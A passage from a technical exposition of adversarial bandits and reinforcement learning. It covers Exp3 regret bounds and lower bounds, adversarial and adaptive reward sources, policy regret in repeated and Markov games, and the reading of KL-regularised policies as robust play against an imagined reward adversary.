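The estimates in step 2 are inaccurate in any one round but correct on average, because dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not play the arm. If an arm has probability 0.1 and a loss of 1, its estimate is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. Step 3 moves probability away from arms with large estimated losses without ever ruling them out. An arm that the learner has stopped playing adds nothing to its total while the others' totals grow, so it gradually becomes more likely again. The original version uses rewards, so an unplayed arm does not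 become more likely in this way, and the algorithm mixes in a small uniform probability to keep the learner trying every arm.

To bound the regret, first suppose the source is oblivious and consider the sum *W* = Σᵢ exp(−η*L̂*ᵢ), which starts at *K*. Each round multiplies *W* by Σᵢ *p*ᵢ exp(−ηℓ̂ᵢ), where ℓ̂ᵢ is the new estimate. Because exp(−*z*) is at most 1 − *z* + *z*²/2 when *z* is not negative, this factor is at most

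1 − η Σᵢ *p*ᵢℓ̂ᵢ + (η²/2) Σᵢ *p*ᵢℓ̂ᵢ².

Only the drawn arm has a non-zero estimate, so the first sum is ℓ_I, the loss that the learner actually suffered. The other sum is ℓ_I²/*p*_I. An arm with probability *p* contributes at most 1/*p* when the learner draws it, and so at most 1 on average, which makes at most *K* for all the arms together. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives, on average,

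ln *W* ≤ ln *K* − η × (learner's total loss) + η²*TK*/2.

On the other hand, *W* is at least as large as any one of its terms, so ln *W* is at least −η*L̂*ₖ for every arm *k*, and *L̂*ₖ is on average the arm's true total loss. Putting the two together and dividing by η gives

expected regret ≤ (ln *K*)/η + η*TK*/2.

The first term grows as η shrinks, because the learner is slower to favour good arms, and the second grows with η, because the learner reacts more to noise in its estimates. The bound is smallest when η = √(2 ln *K*/(*TK*)), which makes the terms equal and the bound √(2*TK* ln *K*). For 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, η is about 0.0021 and the bound is about 2,146, or 0.021 a round, compared with the 0.9 a round that a deterministic learner could lose.

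If the learner saw every arm's reward, the *K* in the second term would become 1 and the bound would fall to √(2*T* ln *K*), or about 679. Seeing only one reward in ten therefore raises the bound by a factor of √10. Not knowing *T* in advance raises it by a smaller factor, since a learning rate that shrinks over time gives a bound of 2√(*TK* ln *K*), about 3,035 here.

The bound in *Gambling in a rigged casino* was weaker. It grew as *T*^(2/3), which is about 14,600 for the same numbers. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) improved the rate to √*T* with a sharper analysis.

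All these figures are averages over the learner's random draws, and a single run can be much worse. The estimates for rarely played arms vary a great deal, and Auer and colleagues calculate that the regret of their version might be as large as *T*^(3/4). Their remedy, Exp3.P, raises an arm's estimated reward by more when the learner is less likely to play it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi bound its regret by 5.15√(*TK* ln(*K*/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With a 1% risk of failure, this bound is about 13,500 in the example, much higher than the bound on average regret, though the actual regret may not be higher.

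### Why no learner can do much better

Auer and colleagues showed that √*T* is the best possible rate by giving the source a simple random strategy. Before play starts, it secretly picks one arm uniformly at random. That arm pays 1 with probability ½ + ε in every round, and the others pay 1 with probability ½. To make the good arm hard to find, they set ε to √(*K*/*T*)/4 when there are at least as many rounds as arms. With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, ε is 0.0025, so the good arm pays 50.25% of the time.

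The proof compares this environment with one in which all the arms are fair. In the fair environment, an arm gets *T*/*K* pulls on average, or 10,000 in the example. Making one arm slightly better changes what the learner sees only when it pulls that arm, and 10,000 pulls give little evidence of a difference of a quarter of a percentage point. The learner therefore cannot shift its play much towards the good arm. In the example, the proof's inequality limits it to 35,000 pulls of the good arm on average. The other 65,000 pulls each lose 0.0025 in expected reward, so the expected regret is at least 162. The general bound, with a constant chosen for simplicity, is √(*KT*)/20.

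In Wald's terms, the secret choice is a prior that is close to least favourable. As with the sixteen-item sample, an algorithm's worst-case regret is at least its average regret under any prior. The bounds of 162 and 2,146 are far apart, but they grow at the same rate in *T* and differ in *K* only by a factor of √(ln *K*). Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed this factor in 2009 by weighting the arms differently.

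The source in this proof chooses an arm once and then draws rewards at random from distributions that don't change during play, yet it can force regret of the same order as the cleverest adversary can. Hostility during play therefore adds very little to the worst case for a learner that randomises well. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed that regret against fixed distributions needs to grow only as fast as ln *T*, but they keep the same distributions as *T* increases, so the learner eventually has enough data to tell the arms apart. In this proof, ε shrinks as *T* grows, so the learner never has enough. Auer and colleagues attribute the gap between √*T* and ln *T* to this difference and not to the adversary.

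The learner can also compete with stronger benchmarks than the best fixed arm, but the regret bounds are larger. Suppose *N* advisers each recommend an arm, or a mixture of arms, in every round. A variant called Exp4 keeps a weight for each adviser and has a regret of order √(*TK* ln *N*) against the best of them, so the bound stays useful even with a million advisers. Another variant, Exp3.S, competes with sequences that switch arms a limited number of times. With four switches allowed, its bound in the running example is about 22,200, ten times the bound for a fixed arm. That is still well below the trivial bound of 100,000, but with a hundred switches the guarantee would be worthless.

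### Adversarial rewards in a changing state

An adversary can also set the rewards in an MDP. Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery behaves as before, but someone changes the price of a can at every step. A robot that runs its battery down now may be stranded when prices rise. The natural comparison is with the reward that the best fixed policy would have earned in the states it would have visited, which may differ from the robot's.

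Treating every policy as an arm is impractical, since a robot with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies. Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour avoided this in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009) by running a separate copy of an exponential-weights algorithm in each state. Each copy scores an action by its long-run value under the current policy and rewards, so the score includes the action's effect on later states. The method assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and sees the whole reward function after each step.

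The method relies on the fact that the difference between two policies' long-run average rewards equals the average advantage of the better policy's actions over the other's, taken over the states the better policy visits. Low regret in every state therefore gives low regret overall, provided the policy changes slowly enough for the learner's distribution over states to keep up. The regret bound grows as √*T* and depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process and on the logarithm of the number of actions, but not on the number of states.

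Later algorithms need to see only the rewards that the learner collects. Many of them, starting with Alexander Zimin and Gergely Neu's in 2013, represent a policy by how often it visits each pair of state and action in an episode. The expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a convex set, defined by the condition that the learner leaves each state as often as it enters it. The algorithm can estimate rewards as Exp3 does, dividing each observed reward by the probability of visiting its pair. If the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown, this probability is also unknown. Chi Jin and colleagues (2020) therefore divided by an upper estimate of it, which shrinks towards the true value as data accumulate. Their algorithm's regret still grows as √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors.

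In *Sparse reward processes* (Dimitrakakis, 2012), an opponent announces a payoff function at the start of each stage, and the learner then chooses a policy for that stage without knowing the transitions, which stay the same throughout. If the learner knew the transitions, it could solve each stage separately. Because it doesn't, exploring a part of the world that yields no reward in the current stage may help in a later one. The benchmark is the best policy for each stage given the true transitions, which is stricter than the best fixed policy.

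Dimitrakakis makes the payoffs "sparse" by limiting their total over all possible paths. A hostile opponent then does best to concentrate them on the paths that a fully informed learner would be much more likely to take than the actual learner would. For a game with two stages and no payoff in the first, Dimitrakakis shows that a learner who gathers as much information as possible in the first stage minimises an upper bound on its expected loss in the second. He presents this as a partial explanation of curiosity. The result doesn't show that such a learner minimises the loss itself, and if both stages had payoffs, the learner would have to trade information against reward.

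If the opponent is Nature, which draws the tasks from a fixed distribution, the whole process is an MDP and the learner has little need to explore deliberately. Dimitrakakis reports that a greedy learner, which does its best at the current task, performs very well in this case because the changing tasks make it explore anyway. Against an adversary, algorithms that explore deliberately did better than the greedy one.

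### When the transitions are adversarial too

Learning can become hopeless if the source also chooses the transitions. For example, suppose a lock has 20 steps, with two actions available at each. One secret sequence of actions opens it and earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. At each step, the learner is either "on track" or "off track", but it sees these states only as a red or green light. If the colours always mean the same thing, the learner can map the lock in at most 80 episodes by trying both actions in both states at every step.

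Now suppose the source reassigns the colours at random at every step of every episode, without reacting to the learner. Each episode is still an ordinary MDP with two states per step, and the policy that follows the secret sequence still earns 1 every time. But the learner can no longer learn anything from the lights. It has to guess among 2²⁰ sequences, just over a million, and after 100,000 episodes its chance of having opened the lock is less than 10%.

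Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, give a general account of which problems have this weakness. They start from a class 𝓜 of models that the source may use, where a model *M* gives the probabilities of rewards and observations for each decision π. Let *f*ᴹ(π) be the expected reward of π under *M*, and π_M the best decision for *M*. Their measure, the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, is the value of a one-round game around a reference model *M̄*:

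min over *p* of max over *M* of E[*f*ᴹ(π_M) − *f*ᴹ(π) − γ*D*²(*M*(π), *M̄*(π))].

The learner chooses a distribution *p* from which it draws π, and the opponent chooses *M*. The first two terms are the learner's regret if *M* is true. The last term subtracts an amount for the information the learner gains, weighted by γ. *D*² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when *M* and *M̄* would produce the same observations and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The coefficient is the game's value for the worst reference model *M̄*. It is small if every model that would cause the learner a lot of regret is also easy to tell apart from *M̄*.

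When the source keeps one model throughout, regret depends on the coefficient of 𝓜. When an adversary draws a new model each round, the learner faces a mixture of models, and Foster and colleagues prove that regret then depends on the coefficient of the set of all mixtures. They give an algorithm whose regret is at most *T* times this coefficient for a suitable γ, and they prove a lower bound of similar form for algorithms whose regret is not too erratic.

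In a bandit problem, a mixture of reward distributions is another reward distribution, so the set of models does not grow and the adversary gains little by mixing. With *K* arms, the coefficient is roughly *K*/γ, and the best γ gives a regret of order √(*TK* ln *K*), as for Exp3. A mixture of MDPs, however, is usually not an MDP with the same states. In the lock, mixing over the colours hides the state from the learner and turns a small MDP into a bandit with a million arms. Foster and colleagues show that mixing can make the coefficient exponentially larger for MDPs, which agrees with an impossibility result Liu and colleagues proved the same year. These results concern how much data a learner needs. The algorithm of Foster and colleagues solves a difficult optimisation problem in every round, so a problem that needs little data may still take too much computing.

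### Low regret and low reward

A learner can have almost no regret and still get almost no reward, because regret compares it only with the best single arm, which may also be bad. This is not a serious objection to regret when the rewards come from a zero-sum game, because a low-regret learner is guaranteed nearly the value of the game, and no algorithm can guarantee more than that value.

Suppose the source picks a column of a reward matrix in each of *T* rounds, and the value of the game is *V*. The learner's minimax mixture earns at least *V* on average against every column, so it would have earned at least *VT* in total. This total is a weighted average of the arms' totals, so the best arm must have earned at least *VT* too. The learner therefore earned at least *VT* minus its regret. Auer and colleagues prove that a learner can approach *V* in this way without seeing the matrix or the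 source's moves, knowing only the number of its actions and the range of the rewards.

In the two-box game, *V* is 2/3. An Exp3 learner given only the upper bound of 2 on prizes averages at least 0.656 over 100,000 rounds against the most hostile source. If the source instead hides the prize in A half the time, the learner averages at least 0.989, because always opening A would have earned 1. A player who knows the prizes and always uses the minimax mixture averages 2/3 in both cases.

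The objection still applies where *V* is close to zero, as it is when the source may set every reward to zero. A learner with low regret may then earn nothing, but so may a learner using any other algorithm. The objection also applies to adaptive sources that are not opponents. The guarantee of *V* still holds when the source reacts to past play, but such a source might have given far more than *V* to a learner that behaved differently from the start. Ordinary regret counts only the rewards that the source actually set, so it omits those larger rewards, while policy regret includes them.

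## Reward sources that react to what the learner does

An adaptive source can react to the learner's past actions, but it can still plan the whole game in advance, as an oblivious source does. For each round *t*, it chooses a function *r*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) that gives the reward for every possible sequence of actions up to that round. The source is oblivious if *r*ₜ depends only on the last action, *a*ₜ. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) use this description to argue that ordinary regret, the measure by which Exp3 does well, loses much of its meaning when the source is adaptive.

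### Tit-for-tat over a hundred rounds

Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against the source. In each round, both simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The learner gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if only the learner defects and 0 if only the source does. The source plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

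A learner that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Its ordinary regret is calculated with the source's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Against those moves, always cooperating would have earned 3, so always defecting was the best fixed action and the learner's ordinary regret is zero. But if the learner had cooperated throughout, the source would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300. Its policy regret is the difference between 300 and 104, which is 196.

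| The learner always | Reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The cooperator has an ordinary regret of 200 because defecting against 100 cooperations would have earned 500. No learner could earn that much from this source.

A learner that aims for low ordinary regret will end up defecting. Whenever it cooperates, defecting would have added 2 to its reward if the source cooperated and 1 if the source defected, so its ordinary regret is at least the number of rounds in which it cooperates. If its regret grows more slowly than *T*, it must defect in nearly every round of a long game and get a reward of about 1 per round instead of 3. This applies to Exp3, whose guarantee on ordinary regret also holds against adaptive sources.

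Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe the ordinary benchmark as a peculiar situation in which the source reacts to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly plays others. They point out that an algorithm could exploit this. If the source responds to some action by giving zero reward for every action in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating that action has almost no regret, because the benchmark scores every alternative equally badly.

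### Policy regret and the source's memory

Policy regret lets the source respond to the alternative. The two measures are

ordinary regret = max over *a* of E Σₜ [*r*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *a*) − *r*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)],

policy regret = max over *a* of E Σₜ [*r*ₜ(*a*, …, *a*) − *r*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)].

Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal for an oblivious source. With an adaptive source, it may be impossible to keep both low, as tit-for-tat shows. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves this incompatibility with a more extreme source. If the learner's previous two actions were the same, the source gives a reward of ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it gives nothing. The best plan is to play one action for ever, but this has high ordinary regret because a different action would have earned more in every round. A learner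 can have low ordinary regret against this source only by earning almost nothing.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive source. In the proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the source looks up which arm the learner is most likely to play first. If the learner plays that arm, all arms give a reward of 0 from the second round on. Otherwise, they all give 1. With ten arms, the most likely first choice has a probability of at least one-tenth, so the expected policy regret over 100,000 rounds is about 10,000 or more. The source could raise this to about 90,000 by giving rewards of 1 only if the learner starts with its *least* likely arm. In both cases the ordinary regret is zero, because all arms give the same reward in every round. The learner also makes no avoidable mistake, because it has to make the decisive choice before seeing anything.

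This source's rewards always depend on what the learner did in the first round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore consider sources whose rewards depend only on the current action and the learner's last *m* actions, and show how to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm to such sources. The learner divides the game into batches of τ rounds and plays a single arm throughout each batch. At the end of a batch, it gives the algorithm the average reward, as if the batch had been one round. After the first *m* rounds of a batch, the learner's last *m* actions are all the current arm, so the reward is the same as if the learner had played that arm since the start of the game.

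When the algorithm plays against tit-for-tat in batches of 20 rounds, cooperating for a whole batch earns an average of 2.85 to 3 per round and defecting earns 1 to 1.2, so the algorithm can now learn that cooperating is better.

Longer batches leave the algorithm with fewer decisions to learn from. Suppose there are ten arms, 100,000 rounds, rewards between 0 and 1, and a source whose rewards depend on the current action and the one before it. Batches of 20 rounds give Exp3 5,000 decisions, for which its regret bound is about 480 in batch averages, or 9,600 in actual reward. The first round of each batch may still reflect the previous arm, which adds at most 5,000. The total is 14,600, compared with Exp3's bound of 2,146 on ordinary regret. For batches of τ rounds and a memory of *m* actions, the first term grows as √(*T*τ) and the second as *mT*/τ. They balance when τ is of order *T*^(1/3),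 which gives a policy regret of order *T*^(2/3).

Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether any algorithm could improve on this rate. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013), by Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres, showed that none can, apart from logarithmic factors. Their source fixes the arms' rewards in advance and reacts to the learner only by subtracting 1 from its reward for each change of arm. A learner that sees every arm's reward can still keep its regret to order √*T*, but a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it chooses, so it has to change arms to compare them and loses reward each time. Gan's preprint *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) derives the exact rate, which for a fixed number of arms is lower than *T*^(2/3) by a factor of order (log *T*)^(2/3), so plain batching is slightly worse than optimal. Gan's algorithm switches at random moments inside each batch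 and gives more weight to the rewards just before and after a switch.

A source that looks back only one round can also react to actions from much earlier. Suppose it cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. A single defection by the learner makes it defect forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) gives this effect as a reason not to define memory by a sliding window. The batching guarantee avoids the problem by requiring that rewards depend only on the *learner's* recent actions.

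Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, consider that requirement too restrictive for real games, where an early move can influence the opponent's play long afterwards. They instead require the influence of past moves to fade exponentially. This condition excludes strict tit-for-tat, in which one move switches the player from certain cooperation to certain defection, but it allows tit-for-tat with occasional mistakes.

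Liu and colleagues also use a more demanding benchmark, which compares the learner with strategies that react to the opponent, such as tit-for-tat, as well as with fixed actions. They prove that low regret against this benchmark is possible only if the comparison strategies change slowly and have imperfect memories. Even then, minimising this regret directly is a hard optimisation problem, and their efficient method for doing so also needs the opponent's strategy to change slowly.

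### Markov games

Adding states gives the learner many more alternatives to compare. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study a learner that plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each against an opponent in a Markov game with *S* states. A pure reward source is the special case in which the opponent's actions affect only the rewards. In each episode, the opponent chooses its policy by applying a response rule to the learner's last *m* policies, including the current one. An opponent with *m* = 1 therefore responds only to the learner's current policy.

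If the opponent has unlimited memory, policy regret again grows in proportion to *T*, because the opponent can punish the learner forever for its first policy. Limiting the opponent's memory does not prevent high regret if its response rule may change between episodes. Even an opponent that ignores the learner can then force regret that grows exponentially with episode length. The learner faces a mixture of MDPs, as in the lock with changing colours.

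Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the rule to be stationary, meaning the same in every episode, but they prove that this is not enough. In their construction, the game passes through the same states whatever anyone does, and the only reward comes at the last step. The opponent sets that reward to 1 if the learner's policy is one particular secret policy and 0 otherwise. Even a policy that differs from the secret one in only one state earns 0, so the learner has to try policies one by one. With 2 actions, 5 states and 4 steps, there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies, just over a million. This opponent affects only the rewards, so the difficulty applies to pure reward sources too.

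Their solution is to assume that the opponent is *consistent*. If two sequences of learner policies prescribe the same behaviour in some state at some step, a consistent opponent responds to both in the same way at that point. The opponent with the secret policy breaks this rule because its behaviour in the last state depends on what the learner would do elsewhere. Against a consistent opponent with *m* = 1, a learner with deterministic policies has only one response to learn for each combination of step, state and action, which makes 40 responses in the example.

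The resulting algorithm keeps track of which transition probabilities and responses are still plausible, and plays the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. For *m* = 1, its policy regret is at most of order √(*H*⁵*SA*²*BT*), apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with *T*, where *A* and *B* are the numbers of actions of the learner and the opponent. For longer memories, a second algorithm plays each policy for *m* − 1 episodes before collecting data, much as in batching. Its regret also grows as √*T*, but the bound gets worse if some states are hard to reach, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora do not know whether this can be avoided. Consistency reduces the amount of data needed, but the computational problem remains because both algorithms search the whole set of policies.

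The √*T* rate is consistent with the *T*^(2/3) rate of the switching-cost problem, where the source may change the rewards arbitrarily over time. Here the response rule is stationary, so the learner can combine evidence from all the episodes.

### Would a self-interested source be consistent?

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests. Such an opponent would do best to work out the learner's strategy and play optimally against it, which they claim requires consistent play. Arbitrary responses would make the opponent hard to learn from but would not improve its own results.

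The argument holds if the source cannot influence the next state, its payoffs add up step by step, and it makes the best reply to the learner's current policy. Its best move in each state then depends only on what the learner does there, so it is consistent as long as it always breaks ties the same way.

A reward source's best responses to different learners can be inconsistent when its moves have later effects. Suppose an employer can train a worker on the first day at a cost of 1, and training earns the employer 3 on the second day if the worker then works hard. Two workers may behave identically on the first day although only one will work hard on the second. An employer who knows both workers' policies will train only the one who will work hard. This is the best response to each worker, but it is inconsistent because the employer treats the same first-day behaviour differently.

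Incentives create another problem, even when the source controls only rewards. An employer who wants better work on Fridays may withhold Monday's bonus from anyone who is lazy on Fridays. This threat helps the employer because it links the two days, but the consistency assumption rules out such links. So the assumption seems to me to fit a source that reacts to each situation separately fairly well, but to fit one that plans or bargains poorly.

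*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with a smoothness condition and allows both players to see only part of the state. The opponent's response at each step may change only gradually with the learner's expected action at that step, given what the opponent has observed. The policy regret is again of order √*T* if the learner's observations reveal enough about the state. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on *T*. The condition still excludes the employer who trains only one of the two workers, because both workers have the same expected action on the first day.

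Self-interest does not guarantee a stationary response rule either, since a source that is learning will respond differently as it gains experience. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that in repeated games without states, if both players use low-regret algorithms that are *stable*, their policy regret is also low. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last *m* moves has little effect on its choices, and Exp3 meets this condition. But their version of policy regret replaces only the learner's last *m* moves in each round's comparison, so it does not measure how a slowly learning source might have responded if the learner had played differently for a thousand rounds.

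## An imagined adversary who chooses the reward function

An adversary can also exist only in the learner's calculations. If a designer has an estimate of the reward function but doesn't fully trust it, the learner can plan as if an opponent will pick the true reward function from a set of candidates. It then chooses the policy whose lowest reward over that set is highest. This is Wald's minimax rule with the reward function as the unknown state. Many standard algorithms apply the rule implicitly, because penalising a policy for deviating from a reference policy has the same effect.

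### Planning for the worst reward function

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a minimal example with one state and two actions. The rewards for the first and second action are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the learner takes the first action with probability *x*, its worst-case reward per step is the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, so it does best to set *x* = 1/2.

This adversary chooses only once, so a learner that sees its rewards could identify the reward function in one step and take the better action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would earn 9.5 in total, compared with 5 for a learner that always randomises. But if the set also contains every mixture of the two functions, the adversary can choose (1/2, 1/2), under which every policy earns 5 and observing the rewards doesn't help. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, for any compact convex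 set of reward functions, some fixed, possibly randomised, policy guarantees as much as any policy that adapts to the rewards it sees. Adapting would still help against many functions in the set, but it can't improve the worst case, so this is a model of planning more than of learning.

The calculation is manageable even in an MDP because, as in the algorithms for adversarial MDPs, a policy's total reward is a sum of its state-action frequencies (here discounted), weighted by the rewards. For a finite list of candidate reward functions, the learner can solve a linear program to find the frequencies that make the lowest total across the list as high as possible. Uncertain transitions are harder to handle because the total reward is not linear in the transition probabilities.

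The best policy may depend on where the learner starts, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. In a one-step example from Grand-Clément, the adversary picks a number *t* between 0 and 1. The best action in state X gives a reward of 1 − *t*. State Y offers a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives 2*t* − 1. A learner that always starts in Y should take the safe action, because *t* may be 0. A learner that is equally likely to start in X or Y should take the risky action in Y half the time, because its reward rises with *t* while the reward in X falls.

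### The adversary inside a penalty

Designers often keep a learner close to a reference policy π₀, which may be uniform or may be a policy that already works fairly well. A common way to do this is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. In a problem with one state, the learner then maximises

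Σ π(*a*)*r*(*a*) − *c* Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)),

where *c* is the strength of the penalty. Adding such a term is called regularisation. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this learner is also playing a game against an adversary who changes the rewards at a cost.

Their proof uses the *convex conjugate*. Suppose a firm produces quantities μ(*a*) of several goods at a total cost of Ω(μ), and sells them at prices Δ(*a*). The conjugate Ω\* gives the firm's highest possible profit at each set of prices:

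Ω\*(Δ) = max over μ of [Σ μ(*a*)Δ(*a*) − Ω(μ)].

For a well-behaved convex function, taking the conjugate twice gives back the original function. The cost can therefore be written as a maximum over prices:

Ω(μ) = max over Δ of [Σ μ(*a*)Δ(*a*) − Ω\*(Δ)].

Now let Ω be the KL penalty and Δ(*a*) the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action *a*. The conjugate of the penalty is *c*(Σ π₀(*a*) exp(Δ(*a*)/*c*) − 1). Because the learner subtracts the penalty, the maximum over Δ becomes a minimum, and the learner's problem becomes

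max over π of min over Δ of [Σ π(*a*)(*r*(*a*) − Δ(*a*)) + *c*(Σ π₀(*a*) exp(Δ(*a*)/*c*) − 1)].

The first sum is the learner's reward after the adversary's changes, and the second term is a penalty on the adversary that is added to the learner's payoff.

Simple calculus confirms the result. Lowering the reward for action *a* slightly further costs the learner π(*a*) per unit and raises the fee by π₀(*a*) exp(Δ(*a*)/*c*) per unit. The adversary stops where the two are equal, at

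Δ(*a*) = *c* ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)).

The adversary therefore lowers the rewards for actions the learner takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the others. At this point the fee is *c*(Σ π(*a*) − 1), which is zero, leaving the penalised objective.

### Rewards of 1 and 0

Suppose the two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and *c* is 1. The best policy makes each action's probability proportional to π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/*c*), which gives (0.731, 0.269). The adversary's perturbation is ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 for the first action and ln(0.269/0.5) = −0.620 for the second. Subtracting these lowers the first reward from 1 to 0.620 and raises the second from 0 to 0.620.

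| Probability of first action | Change in first reward | Change in second reward | Learner's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 | −0.380 | +0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | −0.588 | +1.609 | 0.532 |
| 1 | almost −0.693 | unlimited | 0.307 |

A learner that took the first action with probability 0.9 would face rewards of 0.412 and 1.609, and could earn more under those rewards by choosing the second action more often. At a probability of 0.731, both actions are worth 0.620, so changing the policy would not increase its reward. The adversary's perturbation is also the best reply to that policy. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

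The learner chooses 0.731 because the adversary would change the rewards if it chose another mixture. If the rewards stayed at (0.620, 0.620), the learner would be indifferent, since any mixture would earn the same. Both players were indifferent in the two-box game, but here only the learner is, because the fee curves upwards and gives the adversary a single best reply.

The same holds in an MDP if the value of an action includes its effect on later rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues trained a learner in a grid where a pill gave a reward of 5 and stepping in water gave −1. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary's best reply was to lower the reward for moving right, towards the goal, and raise the rewards for moving up or down, towards the water. This made all moves from any given square equally good, which the researchers used to check that training had found the optimal policy.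 Under some other penalties, the best policy never takes certain actions. Those actions can be worth less than the rest even after the adversary's changes, so only the actions the learner uses are sure to be equally good.

### What the guarantee covers

Because the fee is zero at the adversary's best reply, a budget can replace it. The adversary may make any changes for which

Σ π₀(*a*) exp(Δ(*a*)/*c*) ≤ 1.

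The reward functions the adversary can reach in this way form the *robust set*. In the example, the policy (0.731, 0.269) earns at least 0.620 under every function in the set. If the true rewards are (0.7, 0.5), which are in the set, it earns 0.646. If the original estimate of (1, 0) was right, it earns 0.731, while always taking the first action would earn 1.

The set leaves out some ordinary mistakes. If the second reward really is 0 but the first is 0.5 instead of 1, the policy earns only 0.366. This function is outside the set, as is every function that lowers the first reward and leaves the second unchanged, because the budget allows one reward to fall only if another rises. Outside the set, the policy is guaranteed less: at least 0.620 minus the fee for the change, which here is 0.620 − 0.324 = 0.296.

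By Jensen's inequality, the budget also prevents the adversary from lowering the reference policy's average reward below its estimated value. The adversary can lower the reward for an action *a* by at most *c* ln(1/π₀(*a*)), which is 0.69*c* for an action that the reference policy takes half the time and 4.6*c* for one that it takes once in a hundred. Using the penalty therefore amounts to trusting the estimate on average for the reference policy's behaviour, and trusting it less for unusual behaviour.

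Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that this way of handling uncertainty is useful when a learner must infer rewards from human preferences. Training language models on human feedback often includes a KL penalty for departing from the model as it was before this training. If people mainly judged that earlier model's answers, the estimated rewards are probably most reliable for similar answers, so the shape of the robust set makes sense. But the duality doesn't ensure that errors in people's judgements fit within the budget, and raters who misreport on purpose are a further problem.

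Somebody therefore has to choose the set, either directly or through π₀ and *c*. If the set allows each reward to be anything from 0 to 1, every policy has a worst case of zero and the learner has no basis for choosing between them. A stronger KL penalty makes the set larger and lowers the learner's guaranteed reward. In the example, the guarantee is 0.931 when *c* is 0.1 and 0.512 when *c* is 10, which is barely more than the uniform policy earns.

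One can also start from a set of reward functions and work back to a penalty. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any such set, some single reward function leads a learner with an entropy bonus to an optimal robust policy. The proof sets the reward to ln π\*(*a*), where π\* is the robust policy, so the designer has to solve the robust problem before writing down the reward function.

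### Bounded rationality, entropy and other routes to the adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, had already derived the game and the indifference result for a single decision with a KL penalty. Their agent cannot compare all its options, so it starts with a prior policy, improves it until its resources run out, and ends up with a mixture. The same mixture protects an agent against an adversary, so someone who sees only the agent's choices can't tell whether it is short of computing time or planning for the worst. Ortega and Lee also note that the adversary has no power when there is no penalty, and that the conjugate method works for other penalties, such as an investor's penalty for risk in portfolio theory.

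*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the result to any objective that is a concave function of the learner's state-action frequencies and meets a continuity condition. Maximising such an objective is equivalent to a game in which an adversary picks a reward function and incurs a penalty that depends on the objective. The learner's policy is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the reward function the adversary picks.

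Brekelmans and colleagues explain that Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor (2021) worked in the opposite direction, starting with a set of reward functions and deriving the matching penalty. They also covered changes in the transitions. For the KL penalty, their set limits each action's reward separately. In the example, it contains the functions that assign a reward of at least 0.620 to both actions. The set of Brekelmans and colleagues contains all of these and others, such as (0.7, 0.5), but has the same worst case.

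Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied a learner that receives a bonus for randomness instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy. The bonus is *c* times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(*a*) ln π(*a*). They proved that this learner is also robust to a set of reward functions, but concluded that it is not robust for the reward function it trains on. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine also argue in an appendix that a larger bonus can make the policy less robust to changes in the rewards. This is surprising because the entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference only by a constant, so both lead to the same policy.

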